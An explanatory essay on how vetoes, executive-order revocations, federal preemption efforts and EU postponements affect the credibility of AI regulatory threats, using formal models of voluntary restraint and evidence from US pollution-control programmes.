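# How vetoes, revocations and preemption fights affect the credibility of AI regulatory threats

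## Regulatory threats and the four reversals in outline

A regulatory threat is the stated or implied prospect that a government will impose binding rules on an industry unless the industry changes its conduct. Such a threat can change what companies do years before any rule exists, and sometimes no rule ever follows. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, described the practice as a second-order system of social control, in which legislators set up incentives and leave firms to adopt the desired conduct themselves. In artificial intelligence, the companies with the most at stake are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

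From 2023 on, these companies had reason to expect binding rules from several governments. President Biden signed an order on AI safety, California's legislature passed a safety bill, other states wrote their own laws, and the European Union adopted its AI Act. Four reversals followed. California's governor vetoed the bill, President Trump revoked Biden's order, the White House and its allies in Congress tried to override the state laws, and the EU postponed part of its Act. Each reversal may have weakened the remaining threats, because developers learned that announced rules often do not take effect. Testing this requires being careful about what a developer expects and how an outsider could know.

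A reversal might damage the credibility of a regulatory threat, meaning how far the firms concerned believe that the threatened rule will be adopted and enforced. *Credibility and War Powers* (2014), on military threats, uses nearly the same definition, "the perceived likelihood that the threat will be carried out". Because credibility depends on perception, firms may doubt a governor who is sincere or believe one who is bluffing.

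### How a rule that does not exist changes conduct

Take a developer that is preparing a new model and could build a safeguard for it, say tight controls against theft of the model plus testing by outsiders. Building it now costs $20 million. A bill before the legislature would make the safeguard compulsory. If the bill becomes law and the state enforces it, a developer that waited will have to add the safeguard in a hurry and hold back its release, at a cost of $60 million. (All the figures are invented.)

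Suppose the developer puts the chance of adoption at 50% and the chance of enforcement after adoption at 80%. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.8 × $60 million, or $24 million. Building now is cheaper, so the developer builds. This is voluntary restraint, a costly safety measure that no law yet requires.

When the governor vetoes the bill, the developer cuts its estimated chance of adoption to 25%. The expected cost of waiting is then $12 million, so the developer postpones the safeguard.

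The break-even point in this example is a combined chance of one in three, and a reversal changes the developer's conduct only if it moves the combined chance across that point. If the chance of adoption had dropped from 90% to 60%, waiting would still cost almost $29 million, so the developer would still build despite the large change in its expectations.

The decision also depends on the chance that *any* government imposes the requirement. If a second state has an independent 40% chance of passing the same rule, the chance of at least one law after the veto is 55%. The cost of waiting rises back to about $26 million, so the veto does not change the decision.

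Besides preparing for a rule, a developer may act early to avert it, since legislators have less reason to require what companies already do. In Halfteck's theory, this motive depends on firms believing the threat and considering enactment likely enough. Good safeguards also reassure customers and lower the risk of lawsuits and accidents. A developer that values those benefits highly enough will build the safeguards regardless of what the legislature does.

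### The four parts of expected constraint

What the developer in the example weighs is its expected constraint: what it expects future rules to cost it. That depends on the chance that a government adopts the rule, the rule's strictness, its date, and the chance that someone enforces it. Roughly,

expected constraint = chance of adoption × chance of enforcement once adopted × cost of complying × discount for delay

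where the discount is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the date recedes.

The formula is crude. Its parts affect one another, because a strict bill draws more opposition and so is less likely to pass. Delay also weakens the threat more than the discount suggests. If the rule in the example were three years off, the developer could build the safeguard later at an ordinary pace. The $60 million penalty for waiting would fall towards $20 million, and the developer would have little reason to start today. A distant date also leaves time to amend the rule before it takes effect.

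Credibility refers only to how likely a rule is to be adopted and enforced. A threat can therefore stay fully credible while the expected constraint falls, because the rule has become milder or will take effect later. In much of the argument over the four reversals, credibility is confused with expected constraint.

### What a veto, a revocation, a preemption bid and a postponement do

In California, as in the US Congress, legislators can override a veto only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 therefore cut the bill's chance of adoption to almost nothing, but it reduced the chance of some other rule much less. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that "California will not abandon its responsibility" and that a California-only approach might well be warranted. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by risk,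 and warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A developer reading the message could reasonably have expected another bill, but could not have known whether it would be less strict or cover more models.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it reaches companies only through powers that Congress has already given the agencies, and the next president can undo it as easily as it was issued. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That document rescinded 78 presidential orders and memoranda, by the count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. It also instructs two policy councils to review everything the government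 had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The revocation therefore ended the order's instructions and lowered the chance that agencies would turn them into lasting rules. A careful developer would have discounted the order from the start, since its survival depended on the next election.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, but agencies can do so only with authority from Congress, and an executive order cannot do so alone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

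Supporters of preemption have tried both routes. In Congress they proposed a moratorium, a fixed period in which states may not pass or enforce certain AI laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee rewrote a ten-year version so that states wanting federal broadband money would have to comply. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, and directed advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department has since joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

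An attempt at federal preemption can undermine state AI laws even if it fails. The laws stay on the books, but their enforcement becomes doubtful, and a state that fears losing federal grants may decide not to pass another. It is harder to tell whether regulation would become more or less strict overall, because a federal law that displaces state rules may impose its own duties.

An EU regulation binds companies directly in every member state, but its duties start on dates set in the text, often years after adoption. Changing those dates requires another law. In 2026, the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These are AI systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, or as safety components of regulated products.

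As the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the delay also exempts systems in the listed areas that reach the market before the new date, unless someone substantially modifies them later. But the same law gives the AI Office, the EU's central enforcement body for the Act, sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For frontier developers, the law therefore postponed some duties but arguably made enforcement more likely.

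### The reversals and what followed them

| Reversal | Date | Rule lost or put at risk | What later took its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of California's SB 1047 | 29 September 2024 | Safety plans, a shutdown ability and liability for developers of the largest models | Frontier-model laws in California and New York, in place by June 2026 |
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110 (signed 30 October 2023) | 20 January 2025 | Federal policy centred on AI risk and safety | Voluntary model testing under an order of 2 June 2026; a voluntary accord with six companies in September 2026, with first deadlines on 31 December |
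| Bid to preempt state AI laws | From mid-2025; executive order on 11 December 2025 | State AI laws, both existing and planned | No preemption statute; three federal frontier bills by 4 December 2026, none overriding stronger state laws |
| Postponement in the EU AI Act | In force by 29 July 2026 | Application date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in listed areas | 2 December 2027 for those systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

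The replacements differ in kind from what they replaced, most of all at the federal level. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and states that nothing in the scheme authorizes mandatory licensing. Yet *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy Press) reports that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). Developers therefore had very little information for estimating how strict the oversight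 would be.

The preemption bid also changed direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, observes that states went on passing AI laws throughout. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper judged in *US Federal* that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers while leaving laws of general application alone. Six months later Trahan was sponsoring one of the three bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

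### Reading expectations from outside

Outsiders can't see a developer's own estimate of whether a bill will pass, and the developer may never have written one down. A developer fighting a bill also has reason to slant its public statements, because it gains by making the bill sound ruinous. Outsiders therefore have to infer a developer's expectations from their observable effects.

Public statements are the easiest evidence to find, and they commit the speaker to the least. SB 1047 had divided the industry, with Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed and Anthropic cautiously in favour, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* collected the reactions to the veto. Google said it looked forward to working with the governor and the federal government on "appropriate safeguards". OpenAI offered to work on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, a list that left out catastrophic risk.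 Statements like these show which rules a company would prefer, or at least wants to be seen preferring, but not how likely it thinks any rule is. Legislators' statements also reflect their interests. In a press release from the California State Senate, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said the debate had forced major labs to get specific about their protections. If he is right, the threat worked without becoming law, but he had just lost his bill and had reason to claim some success.

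Lobbying spending is a harder signal to fake. If a company spends $5 million to lower a rule's chance of adoption by ten percentage points, it must value avoiding the rule at $50 million or more. But outsiders don't know how much the company expects its spending to change the odds. Heavy spending may mean that the company fears a harsh rule or that it thinks the vote is close. Lobbying reports also often lump several issues together. Low spending is just as ambiguous, since a company has no reason to fight a rule it considers certain to fail or certain to pass.

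Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so their disclosures are more sober than press statements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty over which laws apply to harm from chatbots. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of and rarely say how likely each one is. A warning that is added to or dropped from a later filing is better evidence than one repeated every year.

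When a forecasting site asks whether a bill will become law by a given date, the difference between the probabilities before and after a veto directly measures how much forecasters' expectations changed. Developers' expectations may differ, since developers may know more or be less detached. Such questions also tend to cover whether and when a bill is adopted, but not how strict it is or how it will be enforced. Forecasts can be checked against the legislative record. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

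Changes in conduct matter most, because changing conduct is the purpose of a threat, but they are also the hardest to trace to a cause. They include new or weakened safety frameworks (a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then applies), delayed releases, and outside audits. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledge is voluntary and has no deadline for completing the audits. It grew out of the September accord, which the companies signed while Trump was still opposing federal legislation. Duball found no mechanism for enforcing the accord. The companies acted even though the threat of a statute seemed weak, but any of several developments before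 the accord could have produced the same pledge: a run of AI security incidents, a breach of the model-hosting site Hugging Face that led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, and calls from developers themselves to slow down.

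## What formal models predict when a threat becomes less likely

The developer in the earlier example could prepare for a law but could not influence whether it passed. When companies act early to avert a law, its chance of passing depends on how far they restrain themselves, and their response to a fall in that chance is harder to predict.

Economists have mostly modeled this problem for polluting firms. They measure voluntary effort as "abatement", the amount by which a firm cuts its pollution. The reasoning applies to any costly precaution that a government may later demand, such as outside testing of an AI model or stronger security around it.

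### What makes a threat believable

Halfteck treats a legislative threat as a game between a legislator and firms, in which the threat carries an implied promise to drop the law if the firms comply. The firms will comply only if they believe the legislator means the threat (the credibility condition) and think enactment is likely enough to worry about (the effectiveness condition). Credibility in the broader sense defined earlier depends on both conditions.

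A reversal can cast doubt on either lawmakers' intent to regulate or their ability to do so, without affecting the other. California's legislature showed that it was serious by passing SB 1047, but the veto showed that it could not enact the bill without the governor. A legislator who announces a bill for the headlines and lets it die in committee lacks intent rather than ability.

Firms may believe a legislator's threat because she has committed herself beforehand, has a reputation for following through, or is angry enough to legislate even when doing so no longer benefits her. Outsiders can observe some of this. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) argues that officials who hold hearings, open inquiries or send formal requests for information are probably more committed than officials who only talk, so their threats should have more effect.

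Halfteck also notes that a threat can work without majority support and despite a likely presidential veto, since firms may comply before the bill reaches a vote or the president. This advantage seems limited, because firms that think ahead will discount the threat if they doubt the bill would survive a vote and a veto. Once a governor has vetoed one bill, firms will discount similar bills more heavily while that governor is in office.

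Reputation has a similar limit. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a long-lived player who threatens a series of short-lived ones. The long-lived player can benefit from carrying out a threat even at an immediate loss to itself, because later targets become more likely to give in. In AI policy, the companies outlast the officials who threaten them. Trump lost no reputation for toughness by revoking an order that he had never threatened to enforce, and the revocation gave developers no information about California's legislature. It did remind them how fragile executive orders are. If credibility depends on reputation, a reversal should mainly weaken later threats that come from the same official or rely on the same legal instrument.

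### Bargaining with regulators and keeping opponents out of politics

The intuition that reversals reduce restraint has a formal counterpart in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), which models a regulator and a firm negotiating a voluntary agreement under the threat of legislation. The firm will accept any agreement that costs it less than waiting to see whether legislation passes, and the regulator will accept any that is at least as good for it as waiting. With a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and the firm generally makes more effort under it when legislation is more likely. When legislation becomes less likely, the firm expects waiting to cost it less and the regulator expects to gain less from waiting, so they generally agree on less effort.

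In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), firms move first, without negotiating, and choose how much to restrain themselves. Consumers who want stricter rules see this and decide whether to enter politics, which would require them to inform themselves, find one another and agree on a strategy. If they enter, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. The firms can therefore try to restrain themselves just enough that the consumers don't think organizing is worth the effort.

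Voluntary restraint keeps opponents from organizing only when organizing costs are neither very high nor very low. If they are very high, nobody will organize anyway and restraint is a waste of money. If they are very low, only a large concession would stop opponents from organizing, and the firms may prefer to fight. Restraint works over a wider range of organizing costs when firms can coordinate, which Maxwell and colleagues take as an argument for letting industries agree on voluntary measures without breaking antitrust law. Their main prediction, like Segerson and Miceli's, is that a greater threat produces more restraint. They also tested this prediction on releases of toxic chemicals.

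### How a weaker threat can produce more restraint

Lyon and Maxwell, two of the same economists, later built a simpler model in which that prediction sometimes fails. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004) models an industry, an advocacy group and a regulator. An effort of size z costs the industry z² and is worth z to the advocacy group. The regulator wants to maximize benefit minus cost, z − z², which is greatest at z = 1/2, so any law it proposes will require an effort of M = 1/2.

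The industry first chooses a voluntary effort V, which it cannot take back. The advocacy group then decides whether to campaign for a law, at a cost of k. If it campaigns, the regulator proposes the law, which passes with probability p. If the law fails, effort stays at V.

A campaign has a chance p of raising effort from V to M, so the group expects to gain p(M − V) from it. It will stay at home if that is no more than k. Setting the two equal and solving for V gives the smallest effort that prevents a campaign:

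V = M − k/p

Preventing the campaign costs the industry V². Doing nothing costs it M² if the law passes, an expected cost of pM². (Any effort less than V would add to the industry's costs without preventing the campaign.) So the industry acts only if V² is below pM², or equivalently if V is below M√p, which is the most effort worth making to prevent the campaign.

The effort needed and the effort worth making both shrink as the law becomes less likely, but at different rates. The results below are for k = 0.05.

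| Chance that the law passes (p) | Effort needed to prevent a campaign | Most effort worth making | Effort volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

The industry volunteers nothing when p is between about 0.17 and 0.75, because preventing the campaign would cost more than it expects to lose by risking one. At p = 0.5, for example, prevention costs 0.16 and the expected loss is only 0.125. The industry does pay for prevention at p = 0.9, where it costs about 0.20 against an expected loss of 0.225, and at p = 0.15, where it costs 0.028 against 0.0375. Below p = 0.1 the industry doesn't need to do anything, because a campaign would bring the group less than the 0.05 it costs.

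When a law is almost certain, the industry will have to make the effort anyway, and acting first lets it do slightly less. When a law is unlikely, advocates expect so little from a campaign that a small concession is enough to stop them from starting one. In between, advocates expect enough from a campaign to hold out for a large concession, but the industry has a good enough chance of escaping the law that it would rather risk the law than concede that much.

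The effect of a reversal therefore depends on how likely the law was beforehand. A drop in its probability from 0.9 to 0.8 changes almost nothing. A drop from 0.9 to 0.5 ends voluntary restraint, but a drop from 0.5 to 0.15 brings it back, and a further drop to 0.08 ends it again.

However, total safety effort can fall even as voluntary restraint rises. At p = 0.5 the industry volunteers nothing, but the group campaigns and has an even chance of getting a law, so the expected effort is 0.25. At p = 0.15 the industry volunteers 0.17 and there is no law, so total effort is only 0.17.

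The odd result also requires a low campaign cost, because the gap in the middle closes once k is above about 0.074. With k = 0.1, for example, the industry volunteers 0.39 at p = 0.9, 0.30 at p = 0.5 and 0.17 at p = 0.3, so a weaker threat always means less restraint. A reversal may change k as well as p. The fight over SB 1047 left its supporters with a finished text and an experienced coalition, which probably made the next campaign cheaper. The attempt to preempt state laws probably made campaigning more expensive, since advocates had to defend existing laws in Washington while promoting new ones in the states.

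The industry in Lyon and Maxwell's model acts only to avert a law, whereas the developer in the earlier example was preparing for one. The motive to prepare always weakens as the law becomes less likely, so a developer that does *more* after a reversal, when nothing else has changed, was probably trying to avert a law. A developer that cuts back could have had either motive.

### Weak threats and uncertain threats

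A threat is weak if firms think the rule probably won't come, and uncertain if they can't tell how strong the threat is. When the White House finished its framework for testing AI models and then kept it hidden, developers faced an uncertain but not necessarily weak threat.

Uncertainty about the chance of a law may not matter to a developer that only prepares for one. If the developer thinks a 20% chance and a 60% chance are equally likely to be right, its expected cost of waiting is the same as if it were sure the chance was 40%. The uncertainty starts to matter when the developer has to decide how much it must do to keep its opponents from pushing for a law.

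Lyon and Maxwell model an industry that is unsure how much it would cost an opposing group to campaign for a law. The cost can be low, medium or high, and they gradually raise the odds of the two extremes while keeping the average the same. The chance of passage stays at 0.9. With an average cost of 0.17, greater uncertainty raises voluntary effort from about 0.31 to 0.37, because the industry can no longer ignore the possibility that its opponents are well organized. With an average cost of 0.05, greater uncertainty lowers effort from 0.44 to 0.39. A low-cost group can then campaign for free, so only voluntary effort that matched the law would stop it. The industry instead does just enough to stop a high-cost group.

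The paper's abstract casts doubt on the conventional view that only strong and credible threats produce voluntary action. Its simulations support the narrower claim that uncertainty about the opponents increases restraint in an example where a proposed law has a 90% chance of passing. Advocates gain by being unpredictable if firms think they are unlikely to act, and by being predictable if firms think they are likely to.

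### When the regulator can change the odds

So far p has come from outside the model, but in practice officials can work harder for a bill and companies can lobby against it. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) let the regulator raise p through effort, such as gathering evidence to persuade legislators. The regulator stops when the effort needed to raise p further outweighs the benefit, which is the improvement the law would bring over the firm's voluntary effort. The more the firm has already done, the smaller that improvement is and the less effort the regulator makes.

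An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. It uses the costs and benefits from Lyon and Maxwell's model and assumes that raising the chance of a law to p costs the regulator p²/4. If the firm does nothing, the regulator raises p to 0.5. The firm does best by volunteering an effort of about 0.18, which cuts the chance of a law to about 21%. If a reversal doubles the regulator's cost, the firm needs to volunteer only about 0.11, and the chance of a law is then about 15%. In this example, restraint falls as the threat weakens, and there is no middle range of threat in which it disappears.

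The result holds when the firm lobbies too. Fleckinger and Glachant add a contest in which each side's spending affects p, and restraint still lowers the chance of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) also derives p from a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby.

This makes the record harder to interpret. If developers show a lot of restraint while legislation looks unlikely, the weak threat may not have reduced their restraint, or their restraint may have made legislation seem less urgent. A reversal that has little to do with developers' conduct, such as one that results from a presidential election, is better evidence of a weaker threat's effect than a veto that developers lobbied for.

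Early restraint can also weaken later bargaining. In one version of Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm and the regulator negotiate an agreement before the regulator turns to the legislature. Any restraint the firm chooses before the talks reduces the threat of legislation and so leads to a milder agreement. The firm restrains itself early only if the regulator is a tough negotiator. Without the negotiating stage, voluntary restraint leaves the public better off. So if the developers' safety frameworks made legislation look less urgent, they may also have weakened the government's bargaining position in talks like those before the September 2026 accord.

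A voluntary agreement doesn't prove that a threat was at work, though. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, describe how the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in 1993 and withdrew it after fierce lobbying. Later that year the administration presented a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Companies joined for technical help and good publicity, and officials Lyon and Maxwell interviewed did not regard regulatory threats as important to such schemes. Agencies tended to use these schemes when they had no power to require anything. The voluntary federal testing of AI models also took place without a federal mandate, although the Trump administration, unlike Clinton's, had not wanted one.

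### Time inconsistency

A government can have trouble making a believable threat even if its goals never change. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explain why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, using the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and it could discourage building by refusing to pay for dams. But once the houses are standing, its best choice is to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best plan in advance but stops being the best once people have acted.

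A compliance deadline can fail in the same way. Suppose a law takes effect in two years and most companies do nothing to prepare. The government must then either punish much of an industry or grant more time. Each company can foresee that the government will probably grant more time, which gives it a reason not to prepare, because a company that prepares alone spends money with no benefit for now.

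Of the four reversals, only the EU's postponement could plausibly fit this pattern, since the same institutions that had set the dates moved them. The veto, the revocation and the preemption bid came from officials who had never supported the rules. Kydland and Prescott also observe that a change of administration immediately affects what people expect and therefore what they do. For Executive Order 14110, much of that effect should have come when Trump was elected in November 2024, not when he revoked it.

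Kydland and Prescott propose binding policymakers with rules that are hard to change, which favours statutes over executive orders. But they see no mechanism that makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect people's decisions today. An official who postpones a deadline gets immediate relief, while successors bear most of the loss of credibility.

### Weak rules that backfire

Reversals can also leave a rule that is certain but mild. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a rule can make products less safe than no rule at all. In the paper's formal model, a developer first builds a general-purpose AI system with some level of safety. A specialist company then adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product.

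In the paper's simplest example, the developer and the specialist split the revenue evenly. Without a rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If the government requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer invests nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach that level whatever the starting point. The final product then has a safety of 0.49, slightly lower than with no rule. The paper's equations imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, so safety can fall by up to a quarter.

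Rules for both companies work much better. A minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist doubles final safety and raises each company's earnings by a third. Each company would have liked to promise the other more effort, but without a law neither could trust the other's promise.

Laufer and colleagues model a weak rule in force rather than a strong rule that may never come. Their result matters for reversals because legislators often replace a failed bill with a milder one. A successor to SB 1047 that set low standards for companies using AI, and none for those training the largest models, could have been worse than no law. California's later law covers frontier models, so it avoids that mistake. The EU postponed rules on certain uses of AI but left the separate duties of general-purpose model providers in place. If the delayed rules were weak, the model suggests that general-purpose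 developers might even invest more in safety during the delay.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

Lyon and Maxwell treat the industry as a single actor, but AI developers make their own decisions and were divided over SB 1047. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two firms that can avoid disclosure rules by volunteering more information to investors. The firms mostly disclose just enough to avoid regulation. In many cases, though, they can avoid it only if one discloses a lot and the other little, which leaves one of them better off. If neither accepts the worse role, both get regulated. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) finds that when the alternative is a tax, some firms will join a voluntary scheme even if others free-ride. One should therefore expect a few AI developers to restrain themselves while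 others do little.

Suijs and Wielhouwer conclude that regulators may need only the market leaders to cooperate. That conclusion would fit catastrophic AI risk poorly, because supporters of a law may worry most about the least careful developer. If they do, no amount of restraint by a careful developer will persuade them to stop pushing for the law.

The models also leave out any race between firms. A law slows all the developers it covers, but a developer that holds back voluntarily may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Suppose this adds 0.02 to the cost of volunteering in the worked example. The industry would still volunteer at p = 0.9, but it no longer would at p = 0.15, because prevention now costs 0.048 and gambling costs 0.0375. Competition can therefore remove the restraint that a weak threat would otherwise produce, and it can also reduce restraint when there is no reversal.

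The assumption that effort is irreversible is harder to defend. Maxwell and colleagues had in mind pollution controls that a firm builds into its factory. If the firm could remove them as soon as its opponents gave up, the opponents would expect this and campaign anyway. Some AI safety work is similarly hard to undo, such as a redesigned security system, but a safety framework is a document that the company can rewrite. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the labs define the risks in their own commitments, choose the criteria and judge the results, and no institution can force them to delay or withdraw a model. Such promises should do little to discourage a determined advocate. Where the effort is irreversible, a policy reversal will have a delayed effect, since developers will keep the safeguards they have already paid for and cut back only on new ones.

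In the worked example, the law requires an effort of 1/2 whatever its chance of passing, but real bills get milder as their sponsors look for votes. Suppose a strict bill with M = 0.5 and an even chance of passage is replaced by a milder one with M = 0.3 and a 90% chance. The industry volunteers nothing under the strict bill but 0.24 under the milder one. A veto that leads to a weaker but more likely bill can therefore increase restraint. Lyon and Maxwell also assume perfect enforcement, but imperfect enforcement is easier to add to the model, where a law with a 50% chance of enforcement has the same effect as a law with half the chance of passing. A preemption bid that casts doubt on enforcement acts like a fall in p.

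None of these models rules out other reasons for restraint. Fleckinger and Glachant count only effort beyond the level that is profitable in itself. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development* (2025) models one of these other reasons. In its model, the media investigate AI companies and tell users which ones cut corners, and users can then refuse the unsafe product.

p also changes over time. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as an issue matures and p rises, voluntary action may come early, stop for a while and then return. Their game ends after one campaign, but real advocates can try again in the next session or in another state. A developer that expects the threat to recover has reason to keep safeguards that it would otherwise drop. California and New York both had frontier-model laws in place by June 2026, so a developer that dropped its safeguards after the September 2024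 veto might have had to rebuild them in less than two years.

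## Evidence from pollution control and online privacy

Most of the evidence on how firms respond to regulatory threats comes from pollution control, because US factories must report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year. Economists can therefore compare what firms promised with what they emitted. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reviews this research and cites scholars who argue that voluntary schemes work best when backed by a strong threat. Testing that argument requires measuring both the threat and the emissions, and the threat is much harder to measure.

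### Toxic releases and conservation groups

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their model on each state's total releases of toxic chemicals. In the model, companies' restraint keeps their opponents from organizing. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, since a state with more members has more people ready to lobby for stricter rules. Releases fell faster in states with more members, as the model predicts. But those states may differ in many other ways, including which industries they have, and state totals can't separate these influences well.

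Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, used data on individual firms instead. They followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and compared each firm with itself over time to remove the effect of fixed differences between firms. When membership of the Sierra Club, a large conservation group, rose by 10% in the states where a firm had plants, the firm's releases fell by about 3%. The estimate is imprecise and meets only the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance.

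It's also unclear whether the firms were responding to the prospect of new laws. In the same data, plants in states with more Sierra Club members faced more enforcement actions, perhaps because local groups report violations, so some firms may have cut pollution to avoid penalties under existing laws. Membership also mostly reflects how easily opponents can organize, whereas a veto mostly affects whether their campaign can succeed.

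Innes and Sam focused on a voluntary programme called 33/50, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 1991. Firms that joined pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The goals were cuts of a third by 1992 and a half by 1995, measured from 1988, but the agency could not enforce them. Of the 10,167 firms it invited, 1,294 joined. Between 1990 and 1996, members cut their releases by 59% and non-members by 43%.

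Economists disagree about how much of that gap the programme caused, because firms that were going to cut releases anyway may have been more likely to join. Innes and Sam corrected for this and still estimated that membership cut members' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the effect below 19%. Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after controlling for changes over time that affected all firms. Innes and Sam also controlled for such changes, but studied a broader set of manufacturers.

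A firm that had faced an enforcement action in the two years before the programme was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995, membership had reduced inspections by roughly 26–37%, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. The EPA had said that joining would not bring this relief. Many firms therefore seem to have joined to get easier treatment from inspectors who could already punish them, and who would keep that power even if a new bill were defeated.

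Voluntary programmes backed by weaker regulatory threats have done worse. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, cite a study of Climate Challenge, a US scheme whose members did no better than other firms and possibly did worse. Members of another scheme, Climate Wise, used less fuel than other firms only for the first few years.

### A threat that grew and then disappeared

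Brouhle and colleagues studied a case much closer to a reversal. In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on the waste water of US metal finishers, which are mostly small shops that plate and coat metal parts. It proposed stricter limits in 2001, but in February 2003 it announced that metal finishers would be exempt, after its own analysis showed that the rule would close half of the independent shops. While the threat was pending, the agency and the industry also ran a voluntary programme from the end of 1997 to 2002, with goals such as halving the metals that plants released to air and water.

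The study covers 199 plants, 65 of them members of the programme. Average air emissions per plant, in pounds, changed as follows.

| | 1995 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plants | 7,719 | 4,787 | 3,924 |
| Members | 3,464 | 3,472 | 3,214 |
| Non-members | 9,805 | 5,446 | 4,290 |

Average emissions fell by 38% between 1995 and 2002, while the threat lasted, and all of the fall came from plants outside the voluntary programme. Plants in the programme started out cleaner. After adjusting for this and other differences, Brouhle and colleagues found no reliable effect of the programme over the whole period.

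To measure the effect of the threat, they calculated the share of each plant's emissions that came from chemicals covered by the proposed rule. Where that share fell by 10 percentage points, total emissions fell by about a quarter more than elsewhere. Part of this link is arithmetic, because a plant that stops emitting a covered chemical reduces both the share and the total. But the link would have been much weaker if plants had cut covered and uncovered chemicals alike, so the result suggests that plants concentrated on the chemicals the EPA was threatening to regulate.

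This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the proposed rule concerned waste water and the study measured air emissions, on the reasoning that the same processes cause both. Every plant in the sample also faced the threat, so there is no unthreatened group for comparison. Brouhle and colleagues conclude that plants responded to the first proposal and again to the stricter one, but the link between the threat and emissions was only about half to two-thirds as strong in the later years, when the threat was greater.

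Members of the voluntary programme cut emissions less than other plants until about 2000 and more afterwards. This is closer to what one would expect if an industry tries harder to show that a law is unnecessary as the law approaches. Even if that was the strategy, we can't be confident that it led to the exemption, because the EPA's stated reason was the cost of the rule.

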